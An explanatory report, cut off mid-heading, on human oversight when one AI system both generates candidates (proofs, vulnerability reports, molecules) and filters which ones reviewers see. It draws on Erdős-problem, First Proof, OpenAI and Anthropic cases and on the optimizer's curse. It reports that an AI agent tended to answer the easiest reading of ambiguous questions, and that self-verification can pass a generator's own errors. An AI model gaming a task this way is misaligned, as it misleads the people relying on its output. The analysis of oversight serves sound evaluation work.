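# Oversight when the same AI system generates candidates and decides which ones people see

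## What does a reviewer see when one AI system proposes and selects?

AI systems now produce far more proofs, drug molecules, reports of software flaws and research ideas than people can check. Often the system that produces them also picks the few that people will see. A language model may attempt hundreds of open problems, grade its own attempts, and give mathematicians only the ones it graded as correct. Reviewers then see only this selection, and what they can learn from it depends mainly on facts it doesn't show, such as how many of the attempts were good and how many good ones the system discarded. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe one such run, in which a Google DeepMind agent attempted 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and its own verifier passed 212 responses on to human graders.

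### From generation to action

The *generator* is the part of the system that produces *candidates*, which are proposed items that may be right or wrong, such as a proof, a molecule or a reported fault in a program. A *filter* scores each candidate, and a cutoff determines which ones go through. The cutoff may be a score (everything above 0.8) or a number (the best 500). Where testing is expensive, the budget usually sets the number. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the example of a drug company that selects perhaps 500 of 40,000 compounds for laboratory confirmation. Candidates that clear the cutoff form the *shortlist*, and the rest are the *discards*. People review the shortlist, and then somebody acts on the outcome by publishing the proof, making the compound or patching the program. A *generator-filter* is a system in which one AI, or several closely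 related ones, both generates and filters the candidates.

Real pipelines can combine several methods of selection. In the biomedical system of *Hakken* (2026), a language model predicted links between biomedical entities, and software removed those already in a reference database and narrowed the rest to almost 3,000 hypotheses. Experts then chose the three with confidence above 0.8 for laboratory tests, so a score from the pipeline also influenced the human choice. The research-idea system of *Toward Auto-Research* (2026) combines an AI judge's score with a second score for the structure of the idea. It keeps some ideas that the judge scored low and reserves a small quota for more of them.

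People accept these drawbacks because expert time is scarce and most candidates are poor. Feng and colleagues write that their team could not feasibly have evaluated the model's output on every problem. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), a mathematical model of journal reviewing, treats human review as a queue. If reviewers can finish μ papers a month and M arrive, the average paper spends 1/(μ − M) months in review. With a capacity of 100 papers a month, that is a tenth of a month when 90 arrive and a whole month when 99 arrive. At 100 or more, the backlog grows without limit. Filtering out even a modest share of weak papers before review can therefore greatly shorten the wait.

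There is some direct evidence that sorting helps. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) cites work by Kireyev and colleagues on 153 idea contests with over 74,000 submissions. A prediction model that combined language-model ratings with past expert ratings found every finalist the sponsors had picked, with 28.4% fewer reviews than a ranking by average expert score. Most of that reduction came from re-weighting the human ratings, so the result is better evidence for sorting than for using AI to sort.

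### Ten thousand candidates

Suppose a generator produces 10,000 candidates, of which 100 are good. The *base rate*, the share of all candidates that are truly good, is 1%. The filter passes 90% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones. Every candidate then ends in one of four places:

| | Passed to reviewers | Held back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
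| Bad | 990 (false positives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The filter classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 candidates correctly, and its *recall*, the share of all truly good candidates that reach the shortlist, is 90%. But its *precision*, the share of the shortlist that is truly good, is 8.3% (90 out of 1,080), so eleven of every twelve candidates that reach the reviewers are bad.

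The *false discovery proportion* is the share of reported discoveries in a single list that are false. It would be 91.7% if someone reported this whole shortlist as discoveries. The *false discovery rate*, or FDR, is the expected value of that share, roughly its average over many lists made the same way. Usage varies, and Basu and Chakraborty use FDR for the share in a single list.

The general formula needs three numbers. Write b for the base rate, t for the share of good candidates that pass and f for the share of bad candidates that pass. Then

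precision = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the share of the original pool that is both good and shortlisted, and the denominator is the share that is shortlisted. In the example this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), which again gives 8.3%.

The odds that a candidate is good are 1 to 99 in the generator's output. The filter multiplies those odds by t/f, here 9, which gives 9 to 99, or 1 to 11. When good candidates are this rare, precision depends mostly on how well the filter rejects bad ones. A filter that passed every good candidate but still let through 10% of the bad ones would raise precision only from 8.3% to 9.2%. A filter that still passed 90% of the good ones but let through only 1% of the bad ones would raise it to 47.6%.

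Now keep the filter exactly as it was and change the base rate to 10%. The pool holds 1,000 good candidates and 9,000 bad ones, the filter passes 900 of each, and precision is 50%. Base rates in practice vary far more than that. Basu and Chakraborty tested selection methods on chemical data sets in which the share of positives ran from 0.18%, in a search for kinase inhibitors, to 46.2%, in a set on drug side effects. Their main set, a screen of 41,127 compounds for activity against HIV, had 3.5%. The same hypothetical filter, applied to 10,000 candidates at each of these rates, would give:

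| Base rate | Good on shortlist | Bad on shortlist | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 16 | 998 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 3.5% | 315 | 965 | 24.6% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 46.2% | 4,158 | 538 | 88.5% |

So a statement such as "the filter catches 90% of errors" does not settle how far to trust a shortlist. The same filter can deliver a list that is almost all wrong or one that is mostly right, depending on what went into it. (The table also flatters real filters a little, since it assumes that the pass rates stay put when the candidates change.)

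Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, account for the base rate by measuring *verifier gain*, which is the precision of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of the model that produced them. The filter above gains 7.3 percentage points at a base rate of 1% and 40 points at 10%. Lu and colleagues intended the measure for systems in which one model keeps producing answers until another accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is right approaches the precision.

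### What the shortlist leaves out

If reviewers check all 1,080 candidates on the shortlist and judge them correctly, they will count 90 good ones and know the shortlist's precision exactly. Checking a random sample would give them a decent estimate for less work, but neither method measures recall.

A second pool of 10,000 might contain 900 good candidates. A much worse filter passes 90 of them and holds back 810, and it also passes 990 of the 9,100 bad ones. Reviewers again receive 1,080 candidates, 90 good and 990 bad, so however carefully they work, they cannot tell which pool the candidates came from. The original filter found 90% of the good candidates in its pool, while the second found only 10%. That is slightly worse than chance, because 1,080 candidates drawn at random would include about 97 good ones. The difference is entirely in the candidates the filters discarded, so someone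 has to review some of those, for instance a random sample, to detect it.

A shortlist with no errors can still leave out good candidates. In a small example from Basu and Chakraborty, a pool of 100 candidates contains 10 true hits, and one selection method picks five of them and nothing else, for 100% precision and 50% recall. A reviewer of that shortlist would find no error in it, even though the method missed the other five hits.

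Recall in this sense is also limited to the good candidates that the generator produced. If a program has a flaw that the generator never proposed, that flaw is in neither the shortlist nor the discards, so even a full review of both would not find it.

Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities its models find in open-source software. On 2 November 2026 it listed 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This figure is precision, the share of reviewed candidates that proved real. Anthropic labels it "true positives" and, elsewhere on the page, the "true positive rate". In statistics, and in the work of Lu and colleagues, the true positive rate is recall, the share of good candidates that pass. Readers could therefore mistake the figure for the share of all bugs that Claude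 finds.

The results also depend on what counts as good and which candidates people reviewed. According to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic prioritizes findings of high or critical severity, so the 6,376 reviewed candidates are not a random sample of the 37,966, and the other 31,590 could be confirmed at a higher or lower rate.

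An earlier update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), shows how a model's own severity rating works as a filter. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of these highly rated findings. They found that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were both real and deserved a high or critical rating. From these rates, Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 confirmed severe vulnerabilities among the 6,202, which is a fair estimate if the assessed findings are typical of the rest. Some of the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low may also be severe, but the published figures give no way to estimate how many.

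A reader who sees only the successes knows less than the reviewers. Suppose the reviewers in the example publish their 90 good candidates and don't mention the other 990. The published list would look the same whether they had rejected ten bad candidates or a million, so the reader can't calculate precision or recall.

Something close to this happened in mathematics in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from an unreleased model and did not give the number of problems the model had tried. The results are impressive, but readers can't tell from ten successes alone how often the model succeeds. Feng and colleagues criticize the same habit in claims that AI speeds up science, which they say tend to rest on positive cases and leave out the hours people spent checking output that turned out to be wrong.

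In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a far larger release and said that it came with statistics on the number of attempted problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI had something to release on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. Disclosing this share is a real gain in openness, but the share measures neither precision nor recall. Precision depends on how many of the 372 results are correct. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Recall depends on whether the selection rejected any correct proofs among the attempts at the other 3,600 or so problems.

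### How close the filter is to the generator

The arithmetic so far works for any filter, including a coin toss. It leaves open where the pass rates come from, and in particular whether the filter tends to pass the same errors the generator tends to make. That depends partly on how the filter and the generator are related.

The proposer and selector are most closely related when they are the same model, an arrangement Lu and colleagues call self-verification. The model that wrote a proof also grades it, perhaps with a different prompt.

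The model that proposes candidates and the model that selects among them may also belong to the same family, such as a large and a small version from one developer. Researchers measure a model's favouritism towards its own output separately from its favouritism towards other models in its family, since it can have one without the other. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates both, and finds that Claude and GPT models acting as judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral models did not. A higher score is not necessarily bias, because the other model's answer may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several attempts to separate bias from real differences in quality.

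Lu and colleagues count a base model, which has had only its first training on text, and the finished model made from it as two different families. They therefore classify a base Llama 3 model checking the finished Llama 3 as a "cross-family" check, even though one is built from the other.

Models from different companies may still have learned from much the same data, and outsiders can rarely check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of many models on the same questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. The study found no publicly stated link between the two models. They may have shared training data or an undisclosed common origin, but either way, a buyer who used one to check the other would have had almost no protection against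 those errors.

Some filters don't rely on a language model's judgment, such as a laboratory assay or running a program to see whether a reported flaw crashes it. In mathematics, the usual example is Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A language model can accept a wrong proof because it looks plausible, but a proof that passes Lean's check does prove the formal statement attached to it. Someone still has to write that statement, however, and for the ten results OpenAI had the same model translate its own arguments into Lean. Of the 372 results in the October release, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate, but Leech and colleagues noted at the time that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. More generally, Feng and colleagues point out that an expert must still judge whether a formally verified proof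 addresses the intended problem.

That judgement is much harder for some results than for others. The formal statement of the October release's best-known result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is nine lines long, while the paper it certifies is 199 pages. The statement uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematical library, and Leech and colleagues conclude that there is little room for rigging.

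## How often is the shortlist wrong?

Readers can learn a shortlist's error rate only if people check the list and the developer publishes the counts, including failures. Few projects have done both. Google DeepMind published one of the fullest accounts, covering its system's run on the Erdős problems. Of the answers that the system passed and people could grade, more than two thirds were fundamentally wrong. Two months later, an improved version of the same agent did far better on ten other problems, so even one system has no single error rate.

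### 700 open problems

In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom launched a website that catalogues the conjectures Erdős left behind. Feng and colleagues counted 1,179 problems on it, 483 of them solved. The label "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked online for a published solution and didn't find one, so a problem labelled open may already have been solved. From 2 to 9 December 2025 the team ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that then carried the label.

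*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes Aletheia, a generator-filter in which one part writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it. They repeat this until the checker approves a solution or the agent reaches a preset limit. All three parts call a Gemini base model. They work in ordinary mathematical prose, so no proof checker such as Lean verifies the approved solutions.

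The checker approved answers to 212 problems, and people graded them in two rounds. Most of the first-round graders were not specialists in the problem at hand. They aimed to shrink the pile quickly and accepted some noisy judgements as the price. That left 27 candidates, which specialists examined closely, consulting outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new. Twelve of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question itself was open-ended. The other 200 divided like this:

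| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct on the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Precision was therefore 31.5% if any technically correct answer counts, and 6.5% if the answer has to address the question Erdős meant to ask. Counting the 12 ambiguous answers as all wrong or all right would change the looser figure only to 29.7% or 35.4%. The quick first round is a larger source of doubt, since a hurried grader could have rejected a correct proof in an unfamiliar field.

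The 50 valid but meaningless answers mostly came from confusion over terms. Nobody had told Aletheia about the conventions on Bloom's site, and some technical terms have several legitimate meanings ("convolution" can be additive or Dirichlet), so it often proved a statement about the wrong meaning. In other cases, the website or Erdős himself had left something out of the problem statement, which made the problem far too easy. For Problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial problem, and the website had copied the wording faithfully from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but outside experts pointed out that the paper's wording was flawed.

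Some misreadings are systematic. Feng and colleagues also observed that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even one that an expert would immediately recognise as unintended. A filter that only tests whether the proof is valid will pass such answers and may even favour them, because an easy reading is more likely to yield a valid proof.

The 13 good answers remained after a long search through the literature. In five cases, Aletheia had found a solution that was already in print. In three, it had written its own proof, but people later found an earlier one. The other five seemed new. At an earlier stage nine had seemed new, but four were dropped because of what people found in the literature, and none because of a mathematical error. By March 2026 the team had also moved problem 935 to the list of rediscoveries, leaving four that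 seemed new.

Some of the earlier solutions were hard to find. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers problem 1089, though the paper's writers seem not to have noticed. Problem 397 was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 selection exam for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty, and they found that checking the literature and the problems' intended meaning took longer than checking the proofs. Their experts thought none of the surviving results would make a research paper on its own, although the result on problem 1051 led to a paper after people and AI systems generalized it.

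The study reports no human review of whatever Aletheia wrote on the other 488 problems, so its recall is unknown. A table in the study suggests that it was not perfect. The table lists six problems (205, 281, 401, 543, 728 and 729) for which other parties obtained full AI solutions after the first round of grading, and none of the six is among Aletheia's 13. The published counts don't show whether Aletheia failed to find a proof in these cases or found one that the checker or the graders rejected.

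### Ten problems with known proofs

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proved all ten but not published the proofs, and they gave anyone who wanted to try until 13 February. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that the agent, Aletheia, answered six of the ten and that a majority of the experts they consulted accepted all six. It gave no solution to the other four.

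Aletheia scored six out of six only after people had chosen between two runs. The team ran two versions, A and B, on different base models, and both answered the same six problems. Experts accepted four answers from A and five from B, or nine of 12 (75%). The team then named one preferred answer for each problem, and it acknowledges using its own expertise to choose. A reader without such expertise who was given all six answers from one version would have received two bad ones from A or one from B.

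The three failures were quite different. Version B answered problem 5 using an outdated definition of a term, the same kind of mistake that produced many of the 50 meaningless Erdős answers. Experts found version A's answer to problem 8 inadequate. Version A's answer to problem 7 contained a fatal error. The argument needed a quantity called the Euler characteristic to be even, but the reason it gave holds only under finiteness conditions that the proof had not established. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes this error as highly concealed and reports that the model GPT-5.4 had difficulty giving a precise disproof.

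All 12 answers had passed two filters. Aletheia's own checker approved them first, then a separate prompt told Gemini 3 Deep Think to act as a journal reviewer and rate each answer as correct, fixable or wrong. Gemini rated version A's proof for problem 7 as fixable, but the revised proof still had the fatal error. It rejected only one answer, version B's attempt at problem 3. The results list that attempt as "no output", so at least one of the blanks was a discarded answer. Feng and colleagues give no human verdict on it.

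The experts disagreed only about version B's answer to problem 8, which five of seven accepted. They differed over whether its sketchier steps needed more than the "minor revisions" the team's standard allowed, but none of them said the argument was wrong.

### Why the two results differ

Differences between the problems probably account for much of the gap. Every First Proof question had a proof its author had already written, whereas nobody knew which of the 700 Erdős problems were within reach, or even which ones the website stated correctly. This changes the share of answers that are correct before filtering, and therefore the share that are correct after it. The odds that a passed answer was correct were 63 to 137, or about 0.46, in the Erdős run and 9 to 3 in the First Proof runs, 6.5 times as high. A filter that had not improved would show the same gain if the generator's share of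 correct answers had risen from, say, 10% to 42%.

Aletheia's scores on other tests fit this explanation. Feng and colleagues found that it answered 29 of 30 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level and scored 96% on those 29. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of doctoral-level exercises, and a little over 82% of those answers were correct. Precision was lower on the harder problems, even though the agent left many more of them blank.

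But the agent had also improved. The Erdős run used a November 2025 base model that the team later described as substantially weaker than the January 2026 model behind version B, and the software around the model had changed too. No comparison on a common set of problems separates the effect of the better agent from that of the more favorable questions. Running the newer version on the old Erdős list would provide one. The extra reviewing prompt can't have contributed much, because it removed only one answer. If that answer was wrong, keeping it would have lowered precision from 75% to 69%.

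The First Proof sample is also very small. A system that was correct only 61% of the time in the long run would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting six out of six. The graders were not fully independent, because the team recruited them and some had a partial affiliation with Google. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organizers had not graded any answers themselves because they intended the first batch as an informal experiment.

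In *RMA* (2026), at least three mathematicians per problem graded answers to the first batch without knowing which system wrote them. The paper counts Aletheia's four blanks as failures only when it compares systems on all ten problems. That seems right, because someone who needs all ten proofs got six, while someone deciding how far to trust an answer cares only about the answers Aletheia gave.

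### Other systems on First Proof

OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in the first batch and rated six of its solutions as highly likely to be correct. One of the six soon turned out to be flawed, and Feng and colleagues understand that experts accept the other five, so 83% of the solutions OpenAI rated this highly were correct. People also helped with the filtering. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, staff sometimes suggested strategies to retry, asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts.

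For the second batch, which ran from March to June 2026, the organizers appointed expert referees. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports the results of an AI agent of the same name on nine of the ten problems. The referees accepted six of its answers with at most minor revisions and rejected two, again a precision of 75%. The agent left the remaining problem unanswered because of repeated timeouts, not filtering. Across the four competing systems, seven of the ten problems had at least one answer in the top two grades. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading this as a 70% score for any one system. The same caution applies to Aletheia's best-of-two result, since in both cases someone has to identify the good answer.

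In the third batch, released in October, a tool built on Claude Opus 5.5 called Siege declined to submit anything on five of the ten problems, and three of its five answers counted as correct, a precision of only 60%, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1 and a blank earned zero, so it made sense to decline when in doubt. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems in the same batch. A system that often declines to answer may be careful, or it may be weak, and five answers are too few to tell which applies to Siege. *From Solvers to Research* notes that the scores shouldn't be added to those of the second batch, because both the problems and the grading rules had changed.

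### OpenAI's October release

The release of 6 October 2026 was much larger, and its error rate is much less certain. The total of about 4,000 attempted problems is public, but OpenAI's announcement gives no rule for choosing which answers to release and doesn't describe who or what chose them. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports the company's statement that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

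The headline count of 372 problems also includes partial solutions. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of them and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The full solutions number about 234, or 5.9% of the problems attempted.

Nobody has published expert verdicts on a random sample of the 722 manuscripts in the release, so the evidence on errors comes from what readers happened to find. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, says about half were unverified at release. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 (0.4%) within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). That share is best read as a minimum, because readers find errors only in papers they manage to read, and *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), a sceptical paper on the release's claims about prime numbers, calls most of the manuscripts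 unreadable.

A closer look at a few papers found mistakes far more often. Liu describes OSVerify, a tool by Liu's collaborators in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real. It found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. So the error rate could be 0.4% if only withdrawn papers count as errors, or 100% if any mistake counts. Neither number measures the share of main theorems that hold, which is the useful figure for someone who wants to build on the results.

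Errors in the release may also spread from one paper to another. One of its most important claims is about whether any algorithm can always decide if an equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If either result were wrong, the proof would fail too. Treating errors in the 722 papers as independent would therefore misjudge the risk.

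The best-known result, the October statement that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, has held up. In November, as Liu notes, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The October result follows from the hypothesis, under which all the zeros in question have real part exactly 1/2.

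### Software flaws and a DNA search

Anthropic's software findings have the lowest error rate among the large samples that people have checked. Outside firms failed to confirm 5.8% of the reported vulnerabilities they had reviewed by November 2026. The rate may be low because a reviewer, or the model itself before it reports a flaw, can often test the suspected flaw by running the program.

As with the Erdős problems, a stricter definition of "good" lowers precision here. Of the reviewed findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, 9.4% were not real, and another 28.2% were real but less serious than rated. A maintainer who trusted every rating would have been wrong about more than a third of these findings.

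Nobody can yet calculate an error rate for Anthropic's best-known biological result of 2026. In September the company announced that AI agents in its biology lab had found a strange DNA pattern in viral genomes, after about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Anthropic presented the find as a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes, but as of early October nobody knew what the new system did. The numbers of agents and hours show how much effort went into the search, but not how many other patterns the agents considered, or how many of those looked just as promising before one became the announced discovery.

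The dispute that followed concerned novelty and human help. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports the objection of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, according to a September article in The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

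Both points affect what the case can show about filtering. If people steered the agents towards a promising region, the find reflects their judgement as well as the system's. If another team already had the result, the pattern may be real but not new, and most of the candidates for new Erdős results were ruled out for that reason. Novelty is especially hard to check when the earlier work is unpublished, because a literature search won't find it. Liu notes a similar complaint about OpenAI's ten mathematical results of August 2026. Researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work.

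The table below collects the counts. "Upheld" follows each set of reviewers' own standard, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Case | Generated | Passed | Checked by people | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 problems attempted | 212 | 212, of which 200 gradable | 63 technically correct, 13 on the intended question |
| Aletheia, First Proof, both versions | 20 attempts at 10 problems | 12 | 12 | 9 |
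| OpenAI, First Proof | 10 problems attempted | 6 rated highly likely | 6 | 5 |
| ProofCouncil, second batch | 9 problems analysed | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Siege, third batch | 10 problems attempted | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| OpenAI, October release | About 4,000 problems attempted | 372 | Unknown | Unknown (3 of 722 manuscripts withdrawn within a day) |
| Anthropic, software flaws to November 2026 | Unknown | 37,966 | 6,376 | 6,009 |
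| Claude Mythos Preview, flaws rated high or critical | 23,019 of any severity | 6,202 | 1,752 | 90.6% real, 62.4% real and that severe |
| Anthropic, DNA search | Unknown | 1 announced | Unknown | Function unknown, novelty disputed |

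## Does a larger search fill the shortlist with errors?

The cases above range in size from ten problems to tens of thousands of reported flaws, and their error rates vary too, but they differ in too many other ways to show whether size matters. The effect of size depends partly on how the system sets its cutoff. If the cutoff is a fixed score, searching ten times as many candidates of the same kind doesn't change precision, because ten times as many good ones and ten times as many bad ones pass. If a testing budget sets the cutoff, the shortlist stays the same length however large the search is, but its scores rise. The top 100 of a billion candidates have much higher scores than the top 100 of a million, so the effect on precision depends on whether a very high score is more reliable than a high one.

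A shortlist from a larger search deserves trust when the errors in the scores are ordinary random noise. It may deserve far less trust when a rare flaw in the scoring method gives a few bad candidates enormous scores.

### The winner's curse

When several companies bid for the same oil field and each estimates how much oil it holds, the winner tends to be the one that guessed too high. Economists call this the winner's curse, and any ranking by an imperfect score has the same problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Andrew Gelman's *The optimizer's curse* (2026) traces the term "optimizer's curse" to that paper.

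Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three options that are all truly worth zero. Each estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so on average the chooser expects 0.85 and gets zero. This disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. With a gap of 1 between neighbouring options, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. With a gap of 3, the disappointment falls to 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixed a simulation error in the original paper. The original gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1.

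For a large pool, write each candidate's score as s = v + e, where v is its true value and e is noise. Suppose that the true values have mean m and variance V, that the noise has mean zero and variance N, and that both follow independent normal distributions. The expected true value of a candidate with score s is then

m + (V / (V + N)) × (s − m)

The fraction is the signal's share of the variance in the scores. When a candidate scores far above average, it is usually partly because the candidate is very good and partly because of a lucky error. In the formula, the signal's share of the excess comes from the candidate's true value and the rest comes from luck.

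Now let m be 0 and both variances 1, so that half of any high score is luck. The scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Here that is a score of 4.6, with an expected true value of 2.3. In the last column below, a candidate counts as good only if its true value is above 3, which is the case for about one in 740 of the pool.

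| Candidates searched | Average best score | Expected true value at that score | Chance that it is worth more than 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 16% |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.6 | 4.3 | 97% |

When the search grows from a thousand candidates to a million, the overestimate rises from 2.3 to 3.4, but the true value of the pick rises by the same amount. Someone who expects 6.9 from the larger search will be more disappointed than someone who expects 4.6 from the smaller one, but will still have the better candidate. The winner's curse is therefore a good reason to distrust a top candidate's estimated value, but not to search less.

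A noisy filter wastes much of the benefit of a larger search. If the noise has nine times the variance of the true values, the best-scoring of a million candidates scores about 15.4 but has a true value of only 1.5. The better filter in the table found a candidate with a higher true value among only a thousand.

As a remedy, Smith and Winkler propose shrinking the estimates in a Bayesian analysis, which the formula above does for the simplest case. If every score is equally noisy, shrinking corrects expectations but leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. The order can change when some scores are noisier than others. A candidate with a score of 3 and a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2.4, while one with a score of 4 and a noise variance of 3 has an expected value of 1, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice. Ranking by raw score favours the candidates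 with the least reliable scores. Correcting for this requires knowing how noisy the scores are, which means testing candidates from across the range.

### How docking works

In drug discovery, chemists can directly test what a larger search does by running the same filter over libraries of molecules of different sizes and trying the top candidates in a laboratory. The filter is usually *docking*, in which a program fits molecules into a pocket on a target protein. Using the protein's three-dimensional structure, the program tries each molecule in many positions and shapes and scores each fit. The score combines the electrical attraction between molecule and protein, the forces at close contact and the energy needed to strip away the water around the molecule. The program then ranks the library by each molecule's best score.

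All of this has to be fast, so it relies on approximations. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) describes a screen of more than 1.3 billion molecules against the σ2 receptor, a protein in human cells. The program tried each molecule in about 3,400 orientations and, on average, 235 shapes. The run took 740,030 hours of computing, or about two seconds per molecule.

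The generator in these screens is a catalogue of molecules that nobody has made yet but that a supplier can readily make to order. Since 2016, the number of molecules available to chemists has grown from 3.5 million to over 29 billion. Chemists order a few dozen or a few hundred of the best-ranked molecules and measure whether they act on the target. The share that do is the hit rate, which is the precision of the tested list.

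Lyu and colleagues docked very large libraries against three receptors and then drew random subsets from the results, from 100,000 molecules up to more than a billion. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved as the subsets grew, and above a million molecules each tenfold increase brought about the same gain. This is roughly what the winner's curse model predicts. Better scores also indicate a better chance of a hit, at least for two of the receptors, where earlier tests of about 500 molecules each had shown that the hit rate rises as scores improve until it reaches a plateau.

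### Artifacts at the top of the list

The very best scores improved faster than the rest as the library grew. Lyu and colleagues examined the molecules with these scores and found that flaws in the scoring method, rather than an unusually good fit to the receptor, explained them. Against the dopamine D4 receptor, many of the molecules were bent into strained shapes that they would hardly adopt in reality. Against σ2, some were penalized too little for shedding water, and others had the wrong electrical charges on their atoms or were in the wrong *tautomer*, a form of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in a different place. In the σ2 screen of 1.3 billion molecules, over 98% of the top 100 were in an incorrect tautomer. Such artifacts had almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

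Lyu and colleagues distinguish these artifacts from ordinary scoring errors, which are much more common and occur throughout the list. The formula for the winner's curse works for ordinary errors because normally distributed noise almost never produces a huge error, so a huge score must partly reflect real value. An artifact's error can be any size. Suppose the million candidates in the table include ten artifacts that each score about 10 and are worth no more than average. They take the first ten places, and the candidate with a score of 6.9 and an expected value of 3.4 comes eleventh. Artifacts this rare, one in 100,000 candidates, would probably not appear in a pool of 1,000.

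A larger search can fill the shortlist with artifacts even if their share of the library stays the same. At a rate of 0.001%, a library of a million molecules contains 10 artifacts and a library of a billion contains 10,000. If artifacts outrank everything else and the laboratory tests the top 100 molecules, they take up 10% of the tests in the first case and all of them in the second. Testing the top 100,000 from the larger library would bring the share back to 10%, because the shortlist would have grown in proportion to the library.

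Lyu and colleagues got the same result in simulations where they drew scores for artifacts and other molecules from separate distributions. At a fixed artifact rate, artifacts came to dominate the top ranks as the library grew. Lyu and colleagues built the simulations on the assumption that high-scoring artifacts exist, so the evidence that they do comes from the inspected molecules, especially from σ2.

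Chemists also cannot easily fix the scoring method in advance. They usually run control screens before a large screen, but these are too small to reveal such rare artifacts. One control set that Lyu and colleagues used for a serotonin receptor had 146,620 molecules, which would contain one or two artifacts at a rate of 0.001%. The scoring flaws also vary by target, so a fix for one receptor may not help with the next.

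### Larger libraries with better hit rates

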